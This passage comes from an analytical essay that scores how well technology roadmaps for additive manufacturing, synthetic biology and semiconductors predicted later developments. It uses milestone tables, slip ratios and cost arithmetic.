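The workshop also called for a national test bed, a centre where researchers could share machines and expert operators. Two later bodies came close to this. In February 2010 representatives of industry, government and universities met in Ohio to launch the Additive Manufacturing Consortium, as Adhesives & Sealants Industry reported. IDA, a research institute that advises the US government, credits the 2009 workshop with inspiring the consortium. In March 2012 President Obama announced a series of manufacturing institutes, and the first, founded that year, was for additive manufacturing. The workshop may have helped additive manufacturing get the first institute,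 but it can't explain why the administration wanted a series of them, mostly for other technologies.

Progress on training was slower. The roadmap recommended certificate programmes for people working in the industry. Years later the National Science Foundation held another workshop, with 66 participants, on what the workforce needed to learn. Simpson, Williams and Hripko (2017) presented it as a step towards closing a gap in knowledge, which evidently still existed. ASTM now runs training for workers at all levels. Whether that fulfils the recommendation depends on how many workers the roadmap intended to have trained.

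The roadmap recommended a new foundation for design software. Ordinary design programs describe a part by its outer surfaces, which suits a machined block but works poorly for the fine internal lattices that a printer can make. Much of the progress Bourell reported in 2016 was instead in free programs and phone apps that let amateurs draw simple objects or turn photographs into printable files. He still listed designs whose best shape for a given load is worked out by software as a future development. By about 2021 engineers could buy programs, such as nTop's, that describe shapes with mathematical functions and handle lattices well. These mostly supplement the older design systems, so the foundation has changed less than the roadmap recommended.

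The recommendation on closed-loop control is the furthest from being met. In closed-loop control, sensors monitor the material as it melts and the machine adjusts during the build, for example by turning down the laser where the metal is too hot. By about 2021, manufacturers of metal printers were selling sensors that recorded the melting, but few machines used the readings to correct faults as they formed. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *The evolution of 3D printing and additive manufacturing*, a product manager at the software company Synopsys said there was still "a lot of uncertainty around build quality", especially for parts that carry loads.

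A 2026 case shows how hard it is to judge progress in additive manufacturing. 3D Printing Industry, a trade news site, reported that a thin-walled panel printed by the aerospace company Northrop Grumman looked fine when it came off the machine but then warped enough to see with the naked eye. Engineers blamed the sudden cooling in a later heat treatment and turned to another alloy that doesn't need that step. Closed-loop control of the printer wouldn't have prevented the warping. The case is therefore evidence that printed parts still behave unpredictably, but only weak evidence about the technology the roadmap recommended.

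The sixth recommendation, to develop recyclable, reusable and biodegradable materials, is the vaguest. Many home printers use a plastic made from plants that breaks down in an industrial composter but hardly at all in a garden. Readers could disagree about whether that counts as a success.

The roadmap scores six out of six if any movement in the right direction counts, but few research recommendations from a thriving field would fail that test.

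### What a checkable cost milestone would have looked like

Affordability would have been easy to turn into numbers. Bourell's 2016 article sets out the cost of a part as the sum of four terms, which in simplified form are:

cost per part = material + (tooling ÷ number of parts) + (hourly equipment cost ÷ parts per hour) + (hourly overhead ÷ parts per hour)

Printing has no tooling cost, so the second term disappears and the cost per part is the same for one part or a million. But a printer makes few parts per hour, so the last two terms are large. Moulding is faster but needs an expensive mould, and a short run spreads that cost over few parts. For a one-kilogram nylon part, Bourell puts the break-even point at just over 100 copies, below which printing is cheaper.

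A hypothetical example gives roughly his result. Suppose a mould costs $10,000 and each moulded part then costs $5, while each printed part costs $100. The break-even point is 10,000 ÷ (100 − 5), or about 105 parts. If engineers halve the cost of printing to $50 per part, the break-even point rises to 222 parts. To compete on a run of 1,000 parts, a printed part can cost at most $15. On a run of 100,000, it can cost at most $5.10, which is 10 cents more than each moulded part costs once the mould is made.

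The 2009 roadmap could have set a target of "a break-even point of 1,000 parts for a standard nylon part by 2019". Anyone could have checked it with one price quote for printing and one for moulding. In this example, meeting the target would have required engineers to cut the cost of printing by 85 percent. The same arithmetic shows that a large technical gain can leave most of manufacturing unchanged. Even if the cost of printing halved, a carmaker ordering 100,000 copies of a bracket would still buy a mould.

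### Revenue and finished parts

Adoption fits this arithmetic. In 2016 Bourell found that carmakers used printing for prototypes and tools but generally not for the cars they sold, because the world builds more than 50 million cars a year. Bentley, which made fewer than 5,000 customised cars a year, was an exception. Aircraft suited the technology better. Boeing had sold fewer than 35 of its 747s a year on average, and its newer 787 was flying with about 30 printed parts.

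Thirty printed parts is a small number for an airliner. A plane of the 747's size has nearly 6 million parts, according to *Additive Manufacturing for Aerospace Maintenance and Sustainment* (Totin, Macdonald and Conner, 2019). Certification slowed adoption, since a manufacturer has to show that a printed part is reliable before it can fly. Military manufacturers use more printed parts. Northrop Grumman claims to have more than 5,000 in use and to have invested more than $70 million, in a press release that AviationPros carried as *Innovation With the 'Additive Advantage'*.

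Unlike the roadmap, the industry's forecasts from 2009 included numbers and dates. In *Direct Part Production from Additive Manufacturing*, Wohlers reports a survey of companies that sold printing equipment and services. Finished parts had made up 15.6 percent of their business in 2008, and the companies expected that share to reach 35.9 percent in five years and 50.5 percent in ten. Wohlers also led the workshop's group on industry targets, so the people writing the roadmap had easy access to percentages like these.

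These figures are shares of the respondents' own business. Shares of all printed parts, or of the whole industry's revenue, could be quite different, since one titanium aircraft fitting can bring in as much money as hundreds of plastic models. A fair check would ask the same kinds of company the same question.

Total industry revenue grew from about $452 million in 1998 to $1.183 billion in 2008, roughly 10 percent a year. Digital Engineering (2009) reported that Wohlers Associates expected it to more than double by 2015. IDA put it at nearly $3 billion as of 2012. If the two sources count the same things, the forecast came true in about three years instead of six, a slip ratio of 0.5. By the mid-2020s, most estimates put annual revenue well above $10 billion.

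The forecasters underestimated revenue, but their caution was understandable. According to Laser Focus World's *New report on additive manufacturing*, growth had averaged only 3.3 percent over the three years to 2009, and 2009 was by far the slowest in many years. Revenue then grew by about 30 percent a year from 2010 to 2015.

Research on better machines was only part of the reason for the boom. Bourell's explanation also includes publicity from the White House, free design software and the expiry of the founding patents, which let new companies sell cheap printers. Because patent expiry dates are public, a roadmap could have dated this last cause almost exactly.

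### A printer in every home

In his 2012 talk, Bourell also made his own forecasts. Within five years he expected more research funding, cheap modelling software, online libraries of parts and an "explosion" of low-cost printers among do-it-yourself enthusiasts. After that he expected printers to become low-cost consumer goods, bought by people who needed to print objects. He also predicted regional print shops modelled on Kinko's, an American chain of copy shops.

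Several of the short-term forecasts described things that had already begun. Cheap machines based on open-source designs had kept unit sales strong even in 2009, a bad year. He cited the new institute for additive manufacturing as an example of research funding, and one of its acting directors spoke at the same session. Such forecasts are useful to an audience that hasn't noticed the trend, but they aren't hard to get right.

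The consumer forecast was bolder, and for a while it seemed to be coming true quickly. The public bought so many small 3D printers for plastic that people spoke of a "Makerbot craze", after one popular brand. Large manufacturers invested in home printing, and Stratasys bought MakerBot in 2013 for about $400 million in shares. But home users found the machines slow and unreliable, and many had little they wanted to print. 3D Systems stopped making its Cube home printer at the end of 2015. MakerBot cut jobs, turned towards schools and professional users, and merged with a Dutch rival, Ultimaker, in 2022.

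Schools kept buying printers, and around 2017 MoldMaking Technology's *Throwback Thursday* noted tabletop printers in "just about every school". In 2016, Bourell himself still listed mass-produced printers as something for the future.

Sales to homes recovered later, when Chinese companies such as Creality and Bambu Lab offered machines that were cheaper and much easier to use. By the mid-2020s, annual sales of small printers were in the millions. Bourell placed his forecast "more than five years" ahead with no end date, so it can't be late. It has come true if he meant that ordinary people would be able to buy a cheap printer that works out of the box, but not, as of 2026, if he meant an appliance that most households own.

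The forecast's lack of a date proved expensive for Stratasys, which acted on the forecast by buying MakerBot within a year of the talk. By early 2015 it was writing off part of the purchase price. The market it had expected arrived years later, and other companies captured most of it.

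## Synthetic biology: the first roadmaps and what was built

Synthetic biologists try to design living cells the way engineers design machines, from parts whose behaviour they already know. A cell's design is in its DNA, a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit called bases. Since the 1970s, genetic engineers have moved genes, the stretches of DNA that a cell uses to make proteins, from one species to another. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Synthetic biology* describes that work as proceeding "on a case by case basis". Synthetic biologists instead wanted a catalogue of standard parts, such as a piece of DNA that switches on the gene next to it. They hoped anyone could then combine these parts to make a cell that detects a poison or produces a drug.

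The *2003 Synthetic Biology Study* (2003), sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, describes the design of an engineered biological system as an ad hoc process in which nobody could accurately predict how the system would behave or when it would be ready. This made it hard to put dates on a roadmap. Two years later, *Foundations for engineering biology* (Endy, 2005) still described the ability to engineer biology quickly and reliably as "quite limited".

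Plans for the field multiplied anyway. Haseloff Lab's *A history of Synthetic Biology through scientific reports* lists nearly 60 documents from 1996 to 2017, though only three have "roadmap" in their titles. The early European roadmaps are mostly about how to organise a field, so they resemble the 2009 additive manufacturing roadmap more than the hydrogen plans.

### Three European plans

A 2005 report by a European Commission expert group, *Synthetic Biology: Applying Engineering to Biology*, gave Europe its working definition of synthetic biology. The group expected the field to let people design biological systems "in a rational and systematic way". According to *Synthetic biology in the view of European public funding organisations*, the Commission funded 18 projects with a total budget of more than €32 million, then discontinued the programme that had paid for them.

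One project from that period, TESSY, was meant to produce a European roadmap. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists TESSY's aims as a common understanding of the field, a strategy with "clear goals, milestones and suitable measures", and activities to attract public and private money. Gaisser, Reiss and colleagues (2009) presented the resulting roadmap, which covers the linked areas of science, funding, knowledge transfer and regulation, in *Making the most of synthetic biology*. They worried that European research was scattered and that a few groups did most of it.

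The UK Synthetic Biology Roadmap Coordination Group's *A synthetic biology roadmap for the UK* came out in July 2012. Roadmapping specialists at the University of Cambridge first ran workshops with more than 72 experts from 55 organisations, which IfM's *The future of synthetic biology in the UK* describes. A panel chaired by Lionel Clarke of Shell then wrote the roadmap. Its five themes are basic science, responsible research, commercial development, markets and international cooperation.

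This mixing of goals had practical reasons. Selling a modified organism in Europe required approval under the laws on genetically modified organisms, and the British panel thought problems with the EU's approval process could keep some products off the market. Its members also remembered earlier public fights over new technologies. A research plan that ignored regulators and the public could have produced organisms that nobody was allowed to use. There was hardly an industry yet, so the panel also saw the workshops as a way to build one.

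The drawback was vagueness about time. Innovate UK Business Connect's *A Strategic Roadmap for Synthetic Biology in the UK* (2012) was meant to define "the likely timeframe and actions required" to establish a world-leading industry. But the panel called its roadmap a "compass-bearing" and warned that the items on its fold-out chart did not have precise timings. Its recommendations set only one calendar deadline, autumn 2012, for a report on research centres.

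### Twelve milestones

Because the roadmaps contain so few dates, the table also includes dated goals that scientists and companies announced in the same years or soon after. The table is a selection of well-known cases, so its hit rate is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

| Milestone | Set | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, systematic design of biological systems (EU experts) | 2005 | No date | Works for some simple circuits | Too vague |
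| Attract public and private money (TESSY's aims) | About 2008 | No amount | Two joint European funding calls by the mid-2010s | Too vague |
| Host the field's sixth international conference in the UK | 2012 | 2013 | London, July 2013 | Met on time |
| UK leadership council | 2012 | No date | In place by early 2013 | Met |
| Network of UK research centres | 2012 | No date | Six centres by 2016 | Met |
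| British involvement in standards | 2012 | No date | Guide published in 2015 | Met |
| World market of $10.8 billion | 2011 | 2016 | About $3.9 billion | Not met |
| Malaria drug ingredient from microbes | 2004 | 2009 | 2013 | Met late (1.8) |
| Complete set of synthetic yeast chromosomes | 2013 | 2017 | 2025 | Met late (3.0) |
| Genome engineering 1,000 times cheaper | 2016 | 2026 | Far short | Not met |
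| 40–50 million litres of Amyris's fuel ingredient in a year | 2011 | 2012 | Company withdrew the forecast | Not met |
| Ability to make 10,000 barrels of algal fuel a day (Exxon) | 2018 | 2025 | Exxon stopped funding the work by early 2023 | Not met |

Seven of the twelve have a due date, and of those only the conference was on time. The British successes all depended only on officials and funders deciding to make them happen, but they still matter. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Biodesign for the Bioeconomy* credits the roadmap with leading directly to the research centres, a commercialisation centre called SynbiCITE, DNA synthesis facilities and a seed fund. Sedgley, Race and Woolfson (2016), in *BrisSynBio*, put the public grant for the Bristol centre alone at £13.6 million. The standards guide appears in a timeline by the Synthetic Biology Leadership Council (2020).

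Europe's coordination is harder to score. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for ERASynBio, a later network of funders from 14 countries, records two joint calls of €15–16 million each, but TESSY's stated aims give no sum to compare this with. The common understanding that TESSY wanted is missing, since *Governing Synthetic Biology* reports that the field has no universally accepted definition.

The lack of a definition matters for the market forecast too. BCC Research, a market analysis firm, expected sales to grow from $1.6 billion in 2011 to $10.8 billion in 2016, or about 47 percent a year. BCC later put the 2016 market at about $3.9 billion, or growth of about 20 percent a year. The British panel knew that such figures depend on what counts as synthetic biology, but wrote that the prospects were substantial "regardless of the accuracy of these estimates". The panel was right that the market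 would grow, but a company that had planned its factories around the forecast would have built nearly three times the capacity it needed.

### A malaria drug from yeast

Artemisinin, the main ingredient of the best malaria treatments, comes from a plant called sweet wormwood. Farmers need more than a year to respond to a shortage, so its price rises and falls sharply. In December 2004, when artemisinin was scarce, the Gates Foundation announced a five-year grant of $42.6 million to develop microbes that could make it.

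The money went to three partners. Jay Keasling's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, would engineer the microbe. Amyris, a company that four Berkeley researchers had founded the year before, would develop an industrial process for using it. The Institute for OneWorld Health, a non-profit drug developer, would deal with regulators and manufacturers. The partners hoped to cut the cost of an adult's treatment from about $2.40 to well under a dollar.

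Yeast naturally makes a molecule that wormwood uses as a starting point for artemisinin. The researchers increased the yeast's supply of that molecule and added plant genes so that the yeast converted it into artemisinic acid, which chemists could then turn into artemisinin. In 2006 the team reported yields of about 0.1 grams of the acid per litre, far too little for a factory. By 2013 they had reached 25 grams per litre, a 250-fold improvement. Keasling estimated that the project had taken about 150 person-years by 2010, including finding the plant's genes and getting the parts to work together.

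The French drug company Sanofi took a royalty-free licence and, in April 2013, announced large-scale production at its factory in Garessio, Italy. If the end of the grant counts as the due date, the milestone took nine years instead of five, a slip ratio of 1.8. Sanofi shipped the first treatments containing the new artemisinin in 2014, and measuring to that date raises the ratio to 2.0. Either ratio is respectable for a project that had to invent much of its own technology.

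Sanofi planned to make 50 to 60 tonnes of artemisinin a year, about a third of what the world needed. In 2015 it made none, and the next year it moved to sell the factory. The process worked, but farmers had planted more wormwood, and the price of plant-derived artemisinin had fallen from a peak of more than $1,000 a kilogram in the mid-2000s to less than $250 by 2015. Sanofi's price, set to make neither a profit nor a loss, was $350 to $400, so drug makers had no reason to pay Sanofi more for the same molecule.

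This failure is easy to overstate, because a factory that can start up in a shortage may discourage the worst price spikes, and one purpose of the project was to steady the supply. For that purpose, the sensible milestone would have been reserve capacity at a stated price. The partners could also have set a cost target below the plant-derived product's price in a good year. The price the project had to beat fell by three-quarters, while its technical dates slipped by a few years.

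### Fuel from microbes

Amyris took its yeast into a much larger market, fuel. Its engineers changed the yeast's genes so that it produced farnesene, an oily liquid that refiners can turn into diesel. In 2011 the company forecast that it would make 40 to 50 million litres in 2012. It withdrew the forecast in February 2012, after struggling to get its large fermentation tanks to perform as well as the small ones had.

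Oil was even harder to compete with than wormwood. In 2015 Amyris reported that farnesene cost about $1.75 a litre to make, while crude oil at $50 a barrel costs about 31 cents a litre. The company moved towards cosmetics and fragrances, whose buyers pay far more per litre, but filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

The British roadmap mentions the oil companies Shell and BP, Amyris, and four other biotechnology companies in connection with biofuels. None of those four became a large fuel producer by engineering microbes. Gevo started making isobutanol, an alcohol that can go into petrol, at a converted ethanol plant in Minnesota in 2012. It stopped within months because of contamination and went back to ethanol for a time. TMO Renewables, which had modified bacteria to make ethanol from inedible plant matter, collapsed in 2013. Biotica, whose technology Amyris had licensed partly for fuels, closed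 the same year. Green Biologics opened a butanol plant in 2016 and shut it in 2019.

The US government shared the companies' optimism. A 2007 law required fuel suppliers to use 500 million gallons of biofuel from inedible plant matter in 2012, but the industry produced only about 20,000 gallons that qualified. Not all of that industry relied on synthetic biology, so the field accounts for only part of the shortfall. Exxon's algae programme, which began in 2009 with the genome pioneer Craig Venter's company, is a clearer test of the field. Exxon had said it might spend $600 million on the programme. In 2018 it set a goal of being technically able to make 10,000 barrels a day by 2025, but it abandoned the effort before then.

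The British panel did write that bringing a process to commercial scale "will invariably take time", and it expected chemicals to benefit sooner than fuels made directly from sunlight. Chemicals were the better commercial prospect because a small tank of an expensive fragrance ingredient can pay for itself, unlike a small tank of diesel.

### Cheap DNA and unpredictable cells

Much of the period's optimism came from the falling cost of reading and writing DNA. Reading DNA, or sequencing it, means working out the order of its bases, and writing it means making a chosen sequence chemically. The British panel graphed both costs and noted that reading had become cheaper much faster than writing.

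| Task | Earlier cost | Later cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a human genome | About $95 million in 2001 | About $500 in 2022 | Roughly 190,000 times cheaper |
| Writing DNA, per base pair | About $10 around 2000 | $0.10–0.30 in 2019 | Roughly 30 to 100 times cheaper |

A base pair is one rung of the DNA ladder. The 2019 price comes from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Gene Editing, Synthesis, and Assembly* (2019) and applies to fragments that the maker hasn't yet purified by growing them in cells.

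No such curve exists for predicting what a cell will do with the new DNA. The same part can behave differently beside another gene, in another strain or at another temperature. A large circuit also takes energy and materials that the cell needs to grow. By 2010 the field's public registry offered more than 5,000 parts, but only about 1,500 of them had been confirmed to work by someone other than the depositor.

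Prediction tools did improve. In 2009 Howard Salis and colleagues published a calculator that predicted how strongly a bacterium would translate a gene into protein, typically to within a factor of 2.3 of the actual level. In 2013 another American group designed control parts that gave a gene a 93 percent chance of being within a factor of two of the intended level. The chance that every gene is within range falls as more genes are added. If ten genes each had an independent 93 percent chance, all ten would be within range only 48 percent of the time (0.93 to the power of 10).

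The best test of whole designs came in 2016, when an MIT-led team used software called Cello to design 60 genetic circuits for the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Forty-five, or 75 percent, behaved correctly in every condition tested without further adjustment. This was a big step for a field that had been designing case by case. But the team worked in one well-studied strain under fixed laboratory conditions. The yeast that made artemisinin had to keep working in a huge tank, and its engineers relied on years of trial and error.

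So a planner who extrapolated from the DNA cost curve would have measured the wrong thing. Cheap DNA helps a laboratory test more designs, but not decide which design to order. The slow step was understanding the cell, and none of the three European plans included a number for that.

### Writing whole genomes

Genome projects depend more directly on the cost of writing DNA, because the designers mostly copy a sequence that already works. In 2008 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled the whole genome of a small bacterium, about 583,000 base pairs, from synthetic pieces. In May 2010 they put a synthetic genome of 1.08 million base pairs into a cell of a related species, and the cell lived and multiplied under the new genome's control. The team had copied a natural genome with small changes and needed an existing cell to put it in. The National Academies dispute some journalists'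 reports that the team had created life.

The institute then removed as many genes as it could, and in 2016 announced a living cell with only 473 genes. Three years later a group in Cambridge built a four-million-base-pair genome for *E. coli* that used 61 of the usual 64 codons, the three-base units that specify a protein's building blocks. *Bilateral exchange in synthetic biology* lists a synthetic *E. coli* genome of this kind among the field's important milestones, but notes that people still call the field "emerging" after more than 25 years.

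Rebuilding the yeast genome was a more ambitious goal. The genome has about 12 million base pairs across 16 chromosomes, and yeast cells are built much more like ours than bacterial cells are. Sc2.0, an international project led by Jef Boeke, set out to replace every chromosome with a redesigned version. The designers removed unstable sequences and added sites where researchers could later shuffle the genes.

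| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First redesigned chromosome arm | 2011 |
| First complete chromosome | 2014 |
| Six of 16 chromosomes | 2017 |
| Original date for finishing | 2017 |
| A cell with more than half its DNA synthetic | 2023 |
| Last of the 16 chromosomes | January 2025 |

In 2013 the project's members expected to finish by 2017. Completing the chromosomes took twelve years instead of four, a slip ratio of 3.0. The ratio is higher for the goal of a single cell that runs on all 16 chromosomes, because the teams had built them in separate strains and still had to combine them. In early 2017, with six chromosomes done, the leaders talked of finishing within a year or two, but it took eight more years, so their forecast was no better than the one from 2013.

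Writing the DNA caused part of the delay, but here too the slow step was getting the cell to work properly. Redesigned chromosomes often made the yeast grow poorly, and the teams had to find the faulty change among thousands. Combining chromosomes that worked separately exposed new faults.

A follow-up called Genome Project-write set a bolder goal in 2016 of cutting the cost of engineering and testing large genomes more than a thousandfold within ten years. Ostrov (2019), in *Technological challenges and milestones for writing genomes*, points out that such projects need many precise synthetic DNA pieces longer than 5,000 base pairs. The price of those pieces has fallen since 2016, but by far less than a thousandfold.

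### The 2019 roadmap

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American network of academic and industrial researchers, produced the first synthetic biology roadmap with many dated technical milestones, due after two, five, ten and twenty years. Paul Freemont of Imperial College London, who had also worked on the British roadmap, predicted in O'Hare's *Synthetic biology roadmap could set research agenda for next 10 years* that the consortium's roadmap would set the whole field's strategy for at least a decade.

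The roadmap explains its reasoning, which the hydrogen plans seldom did. DNA makers build a short single strand, called an oligonucleotide, one base at a time. If each addition succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, about 35 percent of 200-base strands come out complete, but only 0.66 percent of 1,000-base strands do. To get more than 35 percent at 1,000 bases, each addition has to succeed 99.9 percent of the time. The roadmap expresses doubt that the standard chemistry could improve that much and suggests using enzymes instead.

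The table covers six milestones from the roadmap's goals for making and assembling DNA.

| Milestone | Due | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million 200-base strands, under 1 error in 500 bases | 2021 | Commercial chips of about this capacity, with fewer errors | Probably met |
| Redesign sequences to be easier to make but still work | 2021 | Thousands of suitable parts published in 2020 | Met |
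| Reliable 10,000-base-pair fragments, before purification in cells | 2021 | New suppliers offered about 7,000 in 2023 | Missed |
| Reliable 1,000-base strands, under 1 error in 1,000 bases | 2024 | One strand of 1,005 bases in 2023, about 1 error in 790 | Narrowly missed |
| Use machine learning to find sequences that are hard to make | 2024 | Working predictor published in 2020 | Met early |
| Reliable, checked 10,000-base-pair fragments purified in cells | 2024 | Several companies sold them | Met |

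That is four out of six, or 67 percent, much better than the earlier dated promises, but some of the milestones were easy to meet. Companies could already make long purified fragments in 2019 by joining shorter ones in stages, so that milestone is a real advance only if it requires the one-step method named in the heading above it. A single published program is enough to meet the machine-learning milestone.

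The near miss on 1,000-base strands is more impressive than most of the hits. Ansa Biotechnologies, a Californian company, used enzymes, as the roadmap had suggested, and reported that about 28 percent of its molecules were perfect, which implies roughly one error in 790 bases. The milestone also required "robust" production, which a single demonstration doesn't establish, but the roadmap had identified both the obstacle and the likely way around it.

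Unusually, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium checked its own dates. *An Assessment of Short-Term Milestones in EBRC’s 2019 Roadmap, Engineering Biology* (2023) draws on surveys, expert discussions and a literature review from 2021 and early 2022. The assessors found steady progress and called the roadmap a useful predictor of the "direction" of research. Genome engineering and DNA assembly had done well, but shared data and computing were a bottleneck, and the pandemic had closed laboratories and disrupted supplies. Progress in enzymes had made some milestones for the older chemistry less necessary, so strict scoring could count a milestone as missed when the field had found a better route.

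The assessment is less strict than it looks. Its summary chart has three grades: ahead of the prediction, behind it, and a middle grade for progress that "has met, or is expected to meet" it. Because the middle grade combines results with expectations, readers can't calculate a hit rate from the chart. The graders also had ties to the work they assessed. Salis, who chaired the section on DNA, led the laboratory that published both the easier-to-make parts and the machine-learning predictor. In such a specialised field, there may be few qualified graders who haven't worked on the milestones.

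Engineering Biology Research Consortium (2019) also sets goals for host cells, including building a cell from its molecular parts. One step is to get ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, to make more ribosomes outside a living cell. The roadmap's next DNA targets are for 2029, when 1,000-base strands should have fewer than one error per 5,000 bases. Ansa's 2023 strand had about six times that error rate.

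## Semiconductors: a roadmap the industry built to

The roadmap for computer chips has the best reputation of any technology roadmap. It had an advantage over the plans for hydrogen cars and synthetic cells, because chips were already a large and profitable business. A chip is a piece of silicon covered in tiny switches called transistors. Manufacturers print hundreds of chips on a round slice of silicon called a wafer, so making transistors smaller fits more of them on each wafer and lowers the cost of each transistor. Engineers had been shrinking transistors for decades, and the number on a chip had doubled roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. The roadmap was an attempt to work out what the industry would have to invent to keep up that pace.

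### How the roadmap worked

The American chipmakers' association drew up national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997. In 1998 it invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and together they produced the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). From 1999 the group published a full edition every two years and an update in the years between. Each edition covered the next 15 years.

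ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) describes how 839 volunteers worked on that year's roadmap. More than half came from chipmakers, and most of the others came from equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes. They split into twelve working groups for subjects such as design, testing and factories. A central committee drew up tables of headline values for each year, and each group then worked out what its technology would have to do to meet them. If the committee moved a headline date forward by a year, the rows that depended on it moved too unless somebody objected. The committee wanted this pressure from above because working groups tended to be cautious about their own fields.

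The roadmap's most important headline value was the half-pitch, half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires. For memory chips, the roadmap projected that it would shrink from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 65 in 2007, 45 in 2010 and 22 in 2016. Each step is called a node, and its date was the year in which one company made 10,000 chips a month with the new process and a second company followed within three months. The dates therefore describe the leading companies, and most factories were years behind.

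The tables were also colour-coded. A white cell meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew how to reach the value in production. People in the industry called the start of the red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 edition put the wall at 2005, and the 2001 edition put it as early as 2003. The roadmap said that the industry would probably reach some red values late and others never, and that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain. The colours are a rough substitute for the probabilities that most roadmaps lack, because they separate numbers that are close to forecasts (white) from those that are only targets (red).

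### The 2001 edition and what happened

The table compares the 2001 edition with results for density, clock speed, lithography and wafer size.

| Milestone in the 2001 edition | Due | What happened | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 276 million transistors per cm² in mass-market processors | 2007 | About 380 million (Intel, late 2007) | 1.0 |
| 2,209 million transistors per cm² in mass-market processors | 2016 | About 2,600 million (Apple) or 1,600 million (Intel) | 1.0 for Apple, late for Intel |
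| Memory half-pitch of 22 nm | 2016 | 20 nm by Samsung's own label in 2014 | 0.9 |
| 64-gigabit memory chips | 2016 | 8 gigabits was standard in 2016; the largest had 32 in 2023 | Above 1.4 |
| Processor clock of 6.7 GHz | 2007 | 3.0 GHz in PCs, 4.7 GHz in an IBM server chip | Above 3.8 |
| A replacement for optical lithography | 2010 | Extreme ultraviolet, in volume by 2019 | 2.0 |
| 450 mm wafers in volume production | 2013 | Not by 2026 | Above 2.0 |

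The roadmap's forecasts of processor density were very accurate. For 2006, the table forecast 307 million transistors on a 140-square-millimetre chip. Intel's Core 2 Duo, released that year, had 291 million on 143 square millimetres. The 2016 forecast was less accurate, and the error depends on which chip is compared. Apple's phone processor was about a fifth denser than forecast, while Intel's laptop processors were more than a quarter less dense. The density figures were meant for PC processors, so Intel's are probably the fairer test. An error of that size is still small for a 15-year forecast of 32-fold growth.

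The half-pitch of memory chips stayed on schedule, but capacity per chip fell eightfold short of the forecast. JEITA's *半導体技術ロードマップ専門委員会 平成 21 年度報告* (2009), a Japanese industry report on the 2009 edition, lists half-pitches of 45, 32 and 23 nanometres for 2010, 2013 and 2016, almost exactly the values from 2001. The capacity forecast also depended on a better cell design. The area of a memory cell is a × f², where f is the half-pitch and a depends on the layout. The forecast had a falling from 6 to 4 by 2013, but manufacturers never made that change in volume. At the same half-pitch, a cell with a = 6 takes up 50 percent more room than one with a = 4, so a chip of a given size holds a third fewer bits. Manufacturers also chose to make chips much smaller than the 238 square millimetres in the table, which explains most of the shortfall.

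The roadmap did far worse on clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second. The 2001 edition projected a rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007 (Kahng 2002). In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 GHz, and only in short bursts. The previous edition had been closer, projecting 4.15 GHz for 2005, according to Design & Reuse. After clock speeds had risen quickly, the 2001 edition raised that figure to 5.17 GHz, but the fastest PC processor sold in 2005 ran at 3.8 GHz.

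Heat was the main reason clock speeds stopped rising. For years engineers had kept it under control by lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. By about 2004 they couldn't lower the voltage much further without the transistors leaking too much current, so a faster clock meant a hotter chip. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor that year and turned to putting two processors on one chip. The 2001 roadmap had calculated that the fastest processors would exceed their power limits 25-fold within 15 years. The clock speeds in its table depended on closing that gap, which it left to chip designers.

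Some readers ignored the warning about red cells. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* takes its data for 2001 to 2016 from the roadmap, according to its notes. Most of those years were still in the future when he published the chart, but it plots the roadmap's figures on the same line as those for real processors.

### Lithography and wafer size

Lithography prints circuits on a wafer by shining light through a patterned mask. Finer patterns generally need a shorter wavelength. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Lithography* (2001) projected that ordinary optical methods would last through the 65 nm node in 2007 and fail at 45 nm in 2010. Its possible replacements included electron beams and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of about 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the light manufacturers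 were then adopting. Intel was more confident about EUV. Halfhill (2003) reported that Intel planned pilot production with EUV in 2007–2008 and claimed it would be the first company to mass-produce processors that way.

Engineers instead kept the old light source by putting water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image, and by printing the finest patterns in several passes. *ITRS lithography roadmap* (Neisser and Wurm, 2012) reports that the 45 and 32 nm nodes both used optical lithography and that the industry still hadn't chosen a method for 22 nm. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC brought EUV into volume production in 2018 and 2019, and Intel followed in 2023.

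EUV's delay did little harm to density because the roadmap set feature sizes and left the method open. The roadmap listed possible methods only as examples, and the list was quickly corrected. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Lithography* (ITRS, 2003) already included printing through water among the options for 45 nm. Neisser and Wurm also describe a chart that gave the date by which manufacturers had to pick a method for each node, such as the end of 2012 for 22 nm. These deadlines are more useful to a planner than a guess at which method will succeed.

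The industry had no such alternative route to larger wafers. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, so each wafer yields more chips. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Factory Integration* (2001) treated the change as important for keeping costs down, at a time when the price of a factory had risen from $50 million in the 1980s to $2.7 billion. The ITRS committee expected 450 mm wafers in high volume around 2013 and later moved the date up to 2012. EPP Europe reported that the industry was also discussing 675 mm wafers for 2019.

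The plan had the support of the largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which agreed in 2008 to work towards 450 mm wafers from 2012 (*Sematech 450mm program is on track*, 2008). An official at Sematech, the industry's research consortium, called that date "very aggressive". Another Sematech official told the IDG News Service that market conditions would decide the timing, regardless of the roadmap (*Industry Ready for 450mm Wafers, Exec Says*, carried by ABC News). By February 2011 TSMC was talking about production in 2015 or 2016, which Montgomery (2011) thought surprisingly bullish. No company has yet built a 450 mm production line.

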